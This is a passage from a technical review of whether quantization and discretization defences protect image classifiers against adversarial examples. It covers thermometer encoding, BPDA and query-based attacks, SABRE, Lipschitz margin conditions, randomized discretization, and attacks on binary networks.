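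τ̂ₖ(x) = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

Rounding the stand-in up to a whole number gives the true bit. (The paper has "floor", or rounding down, which seems to be a mistake.) The stand-in has slope 1 wherever the bit is on and slope 0 wherever it is off. For a pixel of 0.66 with ten levels, the code is 1111110000, and the attacker gets the pixel's slope by adding the loss's slopes for the first six bits. This estimate is crude because it ignores the bit that would switch on if the pixel rose past 0.70, but it was enough for the attack to work. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031.

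| Network | Designers' attack (LS-PGA) | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50% under PGD, so adding the encoding made the adversarially trained network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training only against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which did not prepare the network for a stronger one. LS-PGA may be weak partly because it computes the loss on mixtures of codes, which the network never receives in use.

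The result for the encoding alone is stronger evidence against discretization, because weak training cannot explain it. Even with half the budget, BPDA cut that network's accuracy to 1%, no better than an ordinary network's. The cell width helps explain why. With 16 levels, each cell is 0.0625 wide, so a budget of 0.031 reaches almost exactly half a cell in either direction. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 93% of them lie close enough to an edge for the attacker to switch the code, so rounding absorbs very little of the perturbation.

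A comparison in *Thermometer Encoding* also suggests that discretization only hides the gradient. Buckman and colleagues adversarially trained a network on pixels that were simply rounded to 16 levels, and its accuracy under attack was 42.1%, compared with 41.8% for their unrounded network. A rounded pixel and its thermometer code carry the same information, so the encoding's extra 37 points must come from how the network uses the separate bits or from a weaker attack. The attack on rounded pixels evidently had a usable gradient, since it cut the accuracy of a rounded network without adversarial training to 3.6%. When BPDA provided a usable gradient for the thermometer code too, the encoding's advantage disappeared.

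These results do not include a thermometer network trained from the start against BPDA. Such a network might do better than 30%, or even better than adversarial training alone. The attack refutes the 80% figure and the claim that the encoding protects by itself, but discretization could still add something to well-executed adversarial training.

### Attacks that need no gradient

BPDA depends on a well-chosen stand-in, so a defender could object that it is tailored to the defence. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) broke thermometer encoding without using any gradient through it. The attack searches for a cloud of perturbations instead of a single one. In each round, it draws 300 random perturbations around a central one, clips them to the budget, queries the model with each and shifts the centre toward those that came closest to fooling it. The loss may jump in steps as a single perturbation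 changes, but its average over the cloud changes smoothly as the cloud moves. The standard settings allow up to 600 rounds, or 180,000 queries per image.

This table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, as a percentage of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. QL, like ZOO, is an older black-box attack that estimates the gradient from queries.

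| Attack | Thermometer alone | Thermometer with adversarial training | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 100.0 | 76.1 | 46.9 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.9 |
| QL | 96.5 | 42.3 | 40.3 |
| NATTACK | 100.0 | 91.2 | 47.9 |

NATTACK was considerably more effective than BPDA against the network with both defences. It reduced accuracy from 88.5% on clean inputs to about 8%, so even the 30% figure was too high. Switching attacks barely affects the network with adversarial training alone, which keeps about 45% robust accuracy. This suggests that its gradients were already informative.

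ZOO failed completely against both thermometer networks, although one of them had no resistance. ZOO estimates the slope by comparing the outputs for two slightly different inputs. If both inputs fall in the same cell, the outputs are identical and the estimated slope is zero. ZOO also never succeeded against the quantized activations of Rakin and colleagues, but the thermometer result shows that ZOO can fail completely even when every image has an adversarial example within the budget.

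QL's success depended heavily on the details of its search. Li and colleagues changed QL one part at a time toward their own method, and its success rate against the same network, with both defences in place, rose from 42.3% to 54.7%, 83.3% and finally 90.9%. Someone who had tested only the first version would have concluded that the defences stopped more than half of all attacks.

An attacker can also train a differentiable substitute for the model, which may itself be non-differentiable, and rely on inputs that fool the substitute to fool the model too. Goodfellow (2017), a co-designer of thermometer encoding, outlined this attack in a talk that also covered the new defence. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, carried it out against the adversarially trained thermometer network that Athalye and colleagues had used. Their attacker doesn't know that a defence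 exists and sees only the scores the network gives each class.

The attacker adds random noise of several strengths to the test images and trains a substitute model to reproduce the target's scores for them. The noise helps the substitute learn how the scores change around each image. In a separate test on MNIST, attacks using substitutes trained without noise needed perturbations about twice as large. Against thermometer encoding, a single substitute fooled the target on 96 to 99 of 100 images, and four substitutes together fooled it on all of them, taking roughly a minute per image.

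These success rates can't be compared with the table above, because Hashemi's group looked for the smallest perturbation that worked and set no fixed budget. With four substitutes, the average perturbation had a size of 2.79, measured as the square root of the summed squares. The usual budget allows at most 1.72, which requires changing all 3,072 numbers by the full 0.031. The attack therefore shows that an imitation can guide a search through a quantizer, but it doesn't show that the network fails at 0.031.

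Hashemi and colleagues also attacked SafetyNet, a detector that rounds a late layer's activations to a few levels and decides from the pattern whether the input is adversarial. Its designers chose the rounding, and a type of classifier with similarly uninformative slopes, to deny the attacker a gradient. Hashemi's group rebuilt SafetyNet for MNIST with four levels and trained substitutes for both the image classifier and the detector. Their images fooled the classifier and the detector together in 98 of 100 attempts. The average perturbation was 3.37, compared with 1.57 for an undefended digit classifier, so the detector may have forced the attacker to make larger changes.

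### Warning signs

A tester often has to judge from the results of only a few attacks whether the gradients were useful. Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that suggest they were not. Four of them are contradictions, in which an attacker with more options achieves less than one with fewer.

One sign of a hidden gradient is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. Someone with the weights can also run the black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is always at least as strong. The transferred images that cut thermometer encoding's accuracy to 67% are one example. The designers' results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, contain a clearer one. The adversarially trained thermometer network scored 94.8% under the white-box attack LS-PGA but 48.7% on images transferred from an ordinary network.

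Buckman and colleagues also varied the number of levels on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their adversarially trained thermometer networks.

| Levels | White-box (LS-PGA) | Transferred from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.9 | 73.0 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 71.1 |
| 16 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 72.9 | 59.3 |
| 64 | 69.4 | 51.8 |

If rounding absorbs perturbations, coarser rounding should give higher accuracy, and it does on the transferred images. Under the white-box attack, LS-PGA, accuracy instead peaks at 16 levels. At 16 levels and above, LS-PGA is weaker than the transferred images by 11 to 18 points, a sign that discretization is hiding the gradient. The transferred images therefore limit the 16-level network to 68% accuracy even without BPDA. With 4 or 8 levels, LS-PGA is not the weaker attack, and with 4 levels a perturbation can push only about a fifth of evenly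 spread pixel values across a rounding edge, so some of the protection at these levels could be real.

Another sign of a hidden gradient is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one. An iterative attack searches the same region with more computation, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. In *Thermometer Encoding*, the network without adversarial training had 48.5% accuracy under FGSM and 50.5% under seven steps of LS-PGA. The two-point gap is small, but PGD normally lowers accuracy far more than FGSM does. Buckman's ordinary network had 46.2% accuracy under FGSM and 1.7% under PGD. The dynamic quantizer of Rakin and colleagues also did better under PGD than under FGSM.

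The third sign is an attack that does not reach full success when the budget is unlimited. With no limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so every classifier must fail. A budget of 0.5 is enough to expose a faulty test, because the attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey, making all images identical, and no classifier can then do better than chance.

Fourth, random search may find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. Random sampling is extremely inefficient in a space with thousands of dimensions, so if it succeeds where the gradient attack fails, the gradient must have been pointing in an unhelpful direction.

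The last sign, a larger budget that brings no more success, needs careful interpretation in discretized models. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and usually many more that work. But a quantizer can cause a real plateau by absorbing perturbations too small to move a value into another cell. The plateau in Panda and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results is probably of this kind, since it ended abruptly once the budget was large enough to push a rounded pixel over a cell's edge. A plateau that continues well past the width of a cell is much harder to explain by absorption.

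A test can be flawed even when none of these signs appear. Li and colleagues found that adversarial images built for one defended network rarely fooled another, and that images built for an ordinary network of the same architecture had very little success against the adversarially trained thermometer network. A transferred attack may therefore be too weak to reveal the flaw.

### SABRE

Six years after the attack on thermometer encoding, IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted a paper on a defence with the same failure. The defence, SABRE (Diallo and Patras), cleans an input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) finds several of the warning signs in SABRE's published results. The defence appeared to keep 92.7% accuracy with a budget of 0.5. PGD with 100 steps was a weaker attack than FGSM, and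 on a set of spoken commands the model was more accurate under attack (95.7%) than without one (83.6%).

Diallo and Patras revised the code twice in response, and Carlini broke all three versions by changing a line or two each time. The cleaning step in the original code was differentiable, but the evaluation had replaced its gradient with that of the identity function. This poorly chosen substitute hid the real gradient, and removing the substitute reduced accuracy to 0%.

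The first revision added rounding, using a custom function meant to have a useful slope. By mistake, the slope was slightly negative almost everywhere. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this error moved every pixel in the wrong direction. When Carlini used the identity in place of the rounding function to compute gradients, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although he had to train the model himself for this test.

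In the second revision, the code rounded values to eight levels with no stand-in. The gradient was therefore zero, PGD made no progress, and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini left out the rounding while searching for adversarial images and restored it for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%. This cruder method, which uses the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, had worked poorly against thermometer encoding. It succeeded here because the rounded values were close enough to the originals.

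Diallo and Patras accepted that in theory accuracy should collapse at a perturbation budget of 0.5, but argued that this "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations". They had also left attacks designed against SABRE to future work. On this view, a defence succeeds if existing attacks fail. Carlini objected that hundreds of defences already meet that standard, and that anyone can study a defence once it is public.

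### What a failed attack leaves open

Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Their argument is therefore strongest where they have produced adversarial examples. A zero gradient is much weaker evidence, because it makes a standard attack fail whether or not adversarial examples exist. Wiyatno and colleagues list the missing gradient among the reasons thermometer encoding works as a defence. That is a mistake, but it would be just as mistaken to treat a missing gradient as proof that a defence doesn't work.

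Defense-GAN was the one defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. It replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. But the real version's search for the closest image is inexact, which disturbed these examples, and BPDA then succeeded on only 45% of images. That result alone couldn't establish whether the other 55% were safe or the attack was too weak. Hashemi's group later fooled Defense-GAN on all 100 images they tested, but again without a fixed budget.

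SABRE is a clearer case of a defence that obscures gradients and also resists attack. On MNIST, its first revision turned every pixel black or white. With the identity as the stand-in and a budget of 0.3, Carlini's attack succeeded on only 21% of images. When he changed the setting so that pixels rounded to one of eleven levels, the same attack succeeded on all of them. The true gradient is useless in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The spacing of the rounding thresholds can. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 can't move them past the single threshold at 0.5. With eleven levels, the thresholds are 0.1 apart, and the same change moves every pixel past at least two of them.

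## The case that protection depends on margins and a stable encoder

A third position is that a quantizer protects an input if the value reaching the quantizer is further from the edge of its cell than an attacker can push it. The protection that SABRE's black-and-white rounding gave on MNIST fits this position. How far an attacker can push the value depends on the attacker's budget and on the layers before the quantizer, which can enlarge or shrink a change.

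### The margin condition

Call those layers the encoder, and let h be the vector they produce from the input x. If the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, then

‖h′ − h‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

where x′ is the altered input and h′ the vector it produces. The smallest such L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. An attacker with budget ε can therefore move h by at most Lε.

Let e₁ be the code nearest to h and e₂ a rival. The difference ‖h − e₂‖² − ‖h − e₁‖² is positive while e₁ is nearer and zero on the edge between the two cells. The shortest path to the edge runs parallel to the line from e₁ to e₂, and each unit of movement along it lowers the difference by 2‖e₁ − e₂‖. The distance from h to the edge is therefore

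m = ( ‖h − e₂‖² − ‖h − e₁‖² ) / ( 2‖e₁ − e₂‖ )

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use this formula for classifiers that give an input the label of the nearest stored example, or prototype. In a codebook with many rivals, the margin is the smallest m over all of them, and the code cannot change while

L · ε < m

Suppose the codes are e₁ = (0, 0) and e₂ = (2, 0), and the vector is h = (0.8, 0). The squared distances are 0.64 and 1.44, so the margin is m = 0.80 / 4 = 0.2. With ε = 0.03, an encoder with L = 5 lets h move by at most 0.15, so the code stays the same. With L = 10, h might move by 0.30, so the code is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. The attack may still fail, because L describes the worst case and the encoder may stretch less near this input or in the direction of e₂. Even if the code changes, the model's final answer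 may not.

If h crosses the edge, rounding makes the attack stronger. A move of just over 0.2 switches the output from (0, 0) to (2, 0), so the later layers receive a change about ten times as large as the change in h.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove the corresponding result for deep networks that end in a nearest-prototype decision. A safe distance of m in the encoder's output guarantees a safe distance of m/L at the input. In the example, m/L is 0.04 for L = 5 and 0.02 for L = 10. The protection depends only on this ratio. Dividing every encoder output and every code by ten shrinks both m and L tenfold, so the protection is unchanged.

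L and ε must also use the same measure of distance. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031 applies to each number in the image separately, which allows a total Euclidean distance of up to 1.72. If L = 5 describes Euclidean distances, h could move by up to 8.6 rather than 0.155.

The more codes an input has, the harder it is to keep all of them unchanged. Suppose each code has a 99% chance of staying unchanged under attack, independently of the others. The chance that all 128 codes of an input stay unchanged is then 0.99¹²⁸, or 28%. For the 576 image patches of Q-MLLM, the chance is 0.3%. To keep all 128 codes unchanged 99% of the time, each would need a 99.992% chance of staying unchanged. Real codes are not independent, and an attacker looks for one perturbation that changes many at once.

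### Amplification inside the network

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) showed what happens when L is large. They compared a network's activations after the first layer on 128 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the clean and attacked activations closer together only for perturbation budgets up to about 3/255, and drove them further apart for larger ones. In another network, the relative difference between clean and attacked activations grew from layer to layer, and grew faster with fewer bits, which Lin and colleagues call error amplification. A perturbation that rounding would remove at the input can grow large enough to cross cell edges in a deep layer.

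They then trained networks with a penalty on stretching. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so twenty layers that each stretch by 1.2 could stretch by a factor of 38 together. The penalty, added to the training loss, is

(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where W is a layer's weight matrix, I the identity matrix and β the strength of the penalty. A matrix with WᵀW = I preserves lengths, so its constant is 1. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a budget of 8/255.

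| Training | No rounding | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.3 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| With penalty (β = 0.001) | 49.1 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 |

In the ordinary network, rounding to 5 bits lowers accuracy by nine points under attack but hardly at all on clean images, so a test on clean images would not reveal the problem. With the penalty, rounding slightly raises accuracy under attack instead. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, which raises accuracy by ten points without any rounding, and rounding adds at most another 2.7 points.

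The theory also has a gap, because a quantizer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two values on either side of a cell edge can be arbitrarily close and still come out a full step apart. Multiplying the layers' constants therefore gives no bound for a network that contains quantizers. The penalty makes values cross cell edges less often, but it doesn't limit the effect when they do.

Stronger attacks removed most of the gain. When Lin and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD at 8/255, using the straight-through estimator for the gradient, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 1% for the ordinary network and 4% for the penalized 1-bit network. At 16/255, both fell to zero. Combined with adversarial training on PGD images, their method raised accuracy at 8/255 from 44% to 50%. They report that it also consistently helped against transferred attacks, but in their own results, without adversarial training, it lowered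 accuracy on transferred PGD images at 8/255 from 64% to 50%.

Lin's group also repeated the experiment of Rakin and colleagues, whose rounded activations had seemed to raise robust accuracy to almost 80%. With 2 bits and adversarial training, the network with the original quantizer was 71.0% accurate under a white-box attack but only 61.6% accurate on transferred images, which is a sign of hidden gradients. Lin and colleagues kept the rounding but replaced the hyperbolic tangent that squeezed the activations with a clipped ReLU. White-box accuracy fell to 48.9%, slightly below the 50.5% of a network without rounding. They conclude that the tangent hid the gradient and that rounding alone added no protection.

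Researchers also applied the idea to compressing weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) uses the Lipschitz constant to measure how much rounding errors in the weights grow from layer to layer. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) reports that choosing the rounding carefully restored adversarially trained networks to their full-precision robustness, and that layers with large Lipschitz constants benefited most.

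### Quantizers behind a constrained encoder

*Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) applied the condition more directly. Its filter, LQ-VAE, encodes an image as 64 numbers, turns each number into a bit, and reconstructs the image from the bits before passing it to an ordinary classifier. A bit is +1 if the number lies between −0.674 and 0.674, and −1 otherwise. If the numbers follow a standard normal distribution, as training encourages, both values are equally likely. A further penalty pushes the ratio of the change in the encoder's output to the change in its input toward 0.1.

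They calculate that a perturbation of 0.3 moves each number by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which flips a given bit with a probability of 0.019. If the bits are independent, all 64 stay the same only 29% of the time, so the filter depends on a decoder that tolerates a few wrong bits. They find that over 90% of adversarial MNIST images from the Carlini–Wagner attack flip fewer than 6% of the bits, or at most three.

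The calculation mixes two measures of distance. The 0.3 is a limit per pixel, and changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by that much gives a Euclidean distance of 8.4. The penalty applies to Euclidean stretching, so even with an encoder that met the target exactly, the 64 numbers could move by a Euclidean distance of 0.84. The calculation also treats the numbers as random draws, but an attacker can search for images and directions that flip the most bits.

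Kyatham and colleagues ran their adaptive test using BPDA with a smooth stand-in for the bits. Accuracy under attack was 83.7% on MNIST and 57.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small grey images of clothing. But the attack was single-step FGSM, and on MNIST it barely outperformed attacks that ignored the filter, which left between 83% and 89% accuracy depending on the classifier. Either the filter removed most of what the attacker added or one step was too few, and a longer attack would be needed to tell which.

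In a more recent test with PGD, Khan and colleagues combined three final decision rules, including nearest prototype, with ordinary and constrained encoders. On MNIST with a budget of 0.20, the nearest-prototype classifier with a constrained encoder kept 52.9% accuracy, while accuracy collapsed for every model with an ordinary encoder. This supports the claim that a margin in the encoder's output helps little without a limit on L.

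Khan and colleagues enforced that limit by adding random noise to training images and penalizing the encoder when its output moved too far. Random noise rarely points in the direction that the encoder stretches most, which is the direction an attacker searches for, so they describe their robustness as empirical, not certified. Computing L exactly is intractable in general, even for two-layer networks. Making L very small doesn't solve the problem either, because an encoder with L = 0 gives every image the same output.

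### Why rounding pixels works on MNIST and fails on CIFAR-10

When a quantizer rounds the pixels themselves, no encoder comes before it, so L is 1 and protection depends only on the margins. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) used this simpler case in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* to compute certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a budget can change the answer for a given image.

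The method lists the codes each pixel could reach. If the nearest code is at distance d and the attacker's budget is ε, the pixel can reach another code only if that code's distance is less than d + 2ε, because the attacker can move the pixel at most ε away from the nearest code and ε closer to the other. With the codes 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, a pixel of 0.10 can reach only codes closer than 0.30, so it stays at 0. A pixel of 0.45 can reach codes closer than 0.65, which includes 1. If an image has ten such pixels and the rest can't change code, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rounded versions. If the classifier gives the right answer for all of them, the image is safe from every attack within the budget, whatever gradient the attacker uses.

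The table shows the results for the 10,000 MNIST test images as percentages. Chen and colleagues gave up on an image if it had too many versions to check. At a budget of 0.10, the limit was about a billion versions.

| Budget | Certified | Too many versions | Some version misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.10 | 96.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.15 | 69.0 | 29.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 25.0 | 74.4 | 0.7 |
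| 0.30 | 4.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 |

At a budget of 0.10, true robust accuracy must lie between 96.4% and 97.7%. No attack could establish it this precisely. This is clear evidence that rounding can protect a model while also destroying its gradient. At 0.30, the certificate provides very little information. BPDA left about 97% accuracy with an adversarially trained classifier, so the true figure could be anywhere between 4% and 97%. Such a guarantee on MNIST is also possible without rounding, as a method that trains the network on bounds for its activations has certified 97.7% at 0.10.

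CIFAR-10 lacks the gap between dark and bright pixels that makes this possible. Chen and colleagues found about 4 million distinct colours in its training images and no clearly separate clusters. In a typical MNIST image, an attacker can switch about 47 of the 784 pixels, which gives 2⁴⁷ versions. For a typical CIFAR-10 image and a codebook of 300 colours, they estimate 300²⁷⁶ versions, a number with 684 digits. That is too many to check, but the count alone doesn't prove that any version fools the classifier. Chen and colleagues argue that at least one is likely to fool an ordinary classifier, because such classifiers have many small regions of error around each image.

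Their attacks support this. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45.5% accuracy without rounding and at most 47.2% with any codebook they tried. For an ordinary network at the smaller budget of 2/255, rounding each colour value to two levels raised robust accuracy from 4% to 18% but lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 38%. Retraining on the rounded images raised robust accuracy to 46% and clean accuracy to 80%. Coarse rounding therefore absorbed some small perturbations but considerably reduced clean accuracy. Finer codes preserve clean accuracy but put more pixels close to a rounding boundary.

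Codes fitted to the data might escape this trade-off by placing the boundaries between codes where few pixels lie. Chen and colleagues prove that they do when pixels form tight, widely separated clusters. In that case, if the classifier tolerates an error of ν in each code, the whole system tolerates attacks of up to 5ν. On Fashion-MNIST with an attack budget of 0.1, two fitted codes gave an ordinary network 48% robust accuracy, ten points more than two evenly spaced ones. On CIFAR-10, the same network had 9% robust accuracy with either 500 fitted colours or 512 evenly spaced ones, although the fitted colours raised its clean accuracy from 84% to 91%.

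### Adding noise before rounding

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) introduces RandDisc, a defence meant to protect pixels near the edge between two codes. It adds random noise to each pixel and replaces the result with the nearest of a few colours sampled from the image itself. If the edge is at 0.50, an attacker who moves a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 would normally switch its code. When the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, the same move only raises the chance of the upper code from 47% to 53%.

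The certificate compares the random images that the defence produces from the clean input with those it produces from an attacked one. It measures the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the classifier gives the right label with probability p and the most likely wrong label with probability r, the right label remains the most likely one as long as

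KL < ½ (p − r)²

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the KL divergence must stay below 0.32, and the limit is 0.5 even for a perfect classifier. If the divergence is below the limit, repeating the procedure and taking the most common label gives the right answer with high probability.

For noise alone, the divergence can reach nε²/(2σ²), where n is the number of values in the image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For MNIST with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.15, this is 174, far too large for a guarantee. Rounding lowers the divergence because a pixel close to one of the colours almost always receives the same code whether or not someone has altered it. On MNIST, a version that also shrinks the image had a higher certified accuracy than the undefended classifier's accuracy under PGD. But the bound adds up over all pixels, and on ImageNet it was useful only for budgets below 0.1/255, a tenth of one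 brightness level.

The evidence for larger budgets therefore comes from attacks. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images under ten steps of PGD. Zhang and Liang used smooth stand-ins for the rounding steps and averaged the gradient over 100 random draws.

| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Rounding to 2 bits per colour value | 20.4 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
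| Noise alone | 57.3 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Noise, then rounding (RandDisc) | 56.0 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| Noise, then a smooth mixture of colours (RandMix) | 60.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |

Rounding alone does almost nothing here, and RandDisc's accuracy was also very low when Zhang and Liang turned off the noise. At the smallest budget, all of RandDisc's gain comes from the noise. At 4/255, adding rounding to the noise raises accuracy from 11% to 29%. RandMix, which replaces each noisy pixel with a weighted average of the colours, does about as well even though it has a usable gradient, so a zero gradient is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of colours also matters, since RandMix's accuracy at 4/255 fell to 15.9% when it used eight fixed colours instead of colours taken from the image.

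However, ten steps is a short attack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) warns that approximate gradients have made evaluations of these defences misleading. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) attacked a similar combination of noise and rounding on 100 ImageNet images, using BPDA and averaging over the noise. The attacks defeated rounding with and without noise, but needed larger perturbations with it.

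The benefit of noise may not come from its unpredictability. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that the randomized defences it examines lose no robustness when made deterministic. This is compatible with RandDisc's collapse without noise, because a deterministic version can still soften the cell edges by averaging the classifier's outputs over a fixed set of noise patterns. Removing the noise altogether makes the edges sharp again.

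*Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023, revised 2025) extends RandDisc from single pixels to small patches. The method adds noise to the patches, clusters them and replaces each patch with a cluster centre. In the more successful version, swRD, the patches overlap and each pixel becomes a weighted average of the patches that cover it. On CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, swRD scored 68.0%, compared with 19.8% for RandDisc and 58.7% for the best of three adversarially trained networks. At 16/255, swRD scored 62.0%.

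They don't explain whether or how the attack's gradient passed through the clustering and rounding, so these figures are weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who adapts. Chen and colleagues expect their argument about crowded pixel values to apply to patches too. Dong and Mao also found that leaving out the noise could raise accuracy on clean inputs, while a suitable amount helped against large perturbations, so some of the protection again comes from the noise.

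Dong and Mao's calculation doesn't support their description of the accuracy as certified. A certificate has to cover every perturbation within the budget, but they estimated the KL divergence only between clean images and particular attacked versions of them. They did this by fitting distributions to samples, and the results depended strongly on a setting of the fitting method. The estimates suggest that patches change less than single pixels under those attacks, except at small budgets, where RandDisc has the lower divergence.

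### Questions that divide the positions

The three positions make different predictions on four questions.

1. Do the results survive attacks built for the discrete step? If rounding only hides the gradient, a good adaptive attack should bring robust accuracy down to that of the same model without a quantizer. If margins matter, the attack should succeed mainly on inputs whose codes lie close to an edge, which a tester can check by sorting the inputs by margin.
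2. Do learned codebooks do better than fixed rounding? They should if training leaves wide gaps between the vectors that belong to different codes. A codebook trained only to reconstruct its input has no particular reason to create such gaps.
3. Does a bottleneck that leaves gradients intact help? A narrow continuous layer or a smooth mixture of codes also restricts what can pass. If it protects as well as a hard quantizer of similar capacity, the protection comes from compression. If only the hard quantizer appears to work, and only until the attacker has a stand-in gradient, it comes from obfuscation.
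4. Does it matter where the attacker enters? Someone who alters the input has to work through the encoder, so the condition is Lε < m. Someone who can write to h directly bypasses the encoder, and only m limits them. If they can write to the activations after the quantizer, there is no cell edge left to cross.

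## Networks with binary or spiking activations under stronger attacks

Rounding the pixels adds one quantizer that an attacker must get past, whereas binary and spiking networks round the activations in every hidden layer. Researchers developed these networks mainly to save memory and energy, then noticed that standard attacks often failed on them. Better attacks have since removed almost all of this apparent robustness from networks without adversarial training.

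### Early tests of binary networks

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) compared ordinary networks with binary ones, whose hidden layers use only +1 and −1 as weights and activations. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their largest MNIST networks, trained without adversarial examples, under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The white-box attack used the network's own gradient, with the straight-through estimator for the rounding. The black-box attack used the gradient of a substitute trained on the network's outputs.

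| Network | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17 | 73 |
| Binary | 78 | 39 |
| Binary, with scaled-down activations | 16 | 54 |

The black-box attack did far better than the white-box attack against the plain binary network, which is a sign of a hidden gradient. The white-box column therefore probably overstates how much binary values protect the network. The scale of the activations may be the cause, because the network in the last row is just as binary but multiplies its activations by a small learned factor, and this alone removed the advantage under white-box attack.

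Galloway and colleagues suspected two kinds of gradient masking. One comes from large class scores, which were about four times larger in a plain binary network than in an ordinary one. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the gradient is proportional to the gap between the probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, a lead of 5 for the right class leaves a gap of 0.007, while a lead of 20 leaves a gap of 0.000000002, which computer arithmetic can round to zero. Defensive distillation hid gradients in a similar way.

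The other kind comes from rounding. The gradient changes abruptly from one input to the next, so a direction computed at one point is not very useful for choosing the next step. Galloway and colleagues thought this kind was harder to overcome and gave even scaled binary networks an advantage against attacks aimed at a particular wrong class.

They supported this with the Carlini–Wagner attack. After 100 rounds, it had reduced nearly all the full-precision networks to zero accuracy, while a plain binary network still had 19% after 1,000 rounds. A version that redrew one layer's binary weights at random for every input had 38%. But this attack puts no limit on how much it can change an image, so the images still classified correctly show only that the search got stuck.

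### Attacks by integer programming

Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, did without gradients. They wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each hidden neuron, a is the weighted sum it receives, and h is 1 if it outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs −1. The solver looks for a perturbation p, no larger than ε in any pixel, that maximizes

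(score of the target class) − (score of the current class)

subject to

a = Σ w · (x + p) in the first layer

a = Σ w · (2h − 1) in later layers, with h from the layer below

L · (1 − h) ≤ a ≤ U · h

where L and U are the lowest and highest values that a can take. Suppose a lies between −9 and 7. Setting h = 0 turns the last constraint into −9 ≤ a ≤ 0, and setting h = 1 turns it into 0 ≤ a ≤ 7. The solver can therefore switch a neuron on only when its sum allows it, as in the real network.

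The formulation is exact because these constraints reproduce the network, including its jumps, without a smooth approximation. If the solver finishes, it has found the best perturbation within the budget. If the target class still scores below the current class under that perturbation, no attack within the budget can make the network choose the target class. The proof covers only one target, which in these tests was the class with the second-highest score.

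The problem is hard because two hidden layers of 100 neurons each have 2²⁰⁰ possible settings of h. A solver can discard large groups of settings at once by letting h take fractional values, which gives a quick upper limit on what any setting in a group could achieve. Khalil and colleagues think these limits are too loose here to discard many settings. With a budget of 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds for two layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds for two layers of 200. With larger budgets, most runs reached the half-hour time limit.

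Their faster method, IProp, solves the problem one layer at a time, starting from the output:

1. Work out which outputs of the last hidden layer would most favour the target class.
2. Choose a few neurons that don't yet have the desired output, at first 5% of the layer's width, and aim to flip them while keeping the neurons that are already right.
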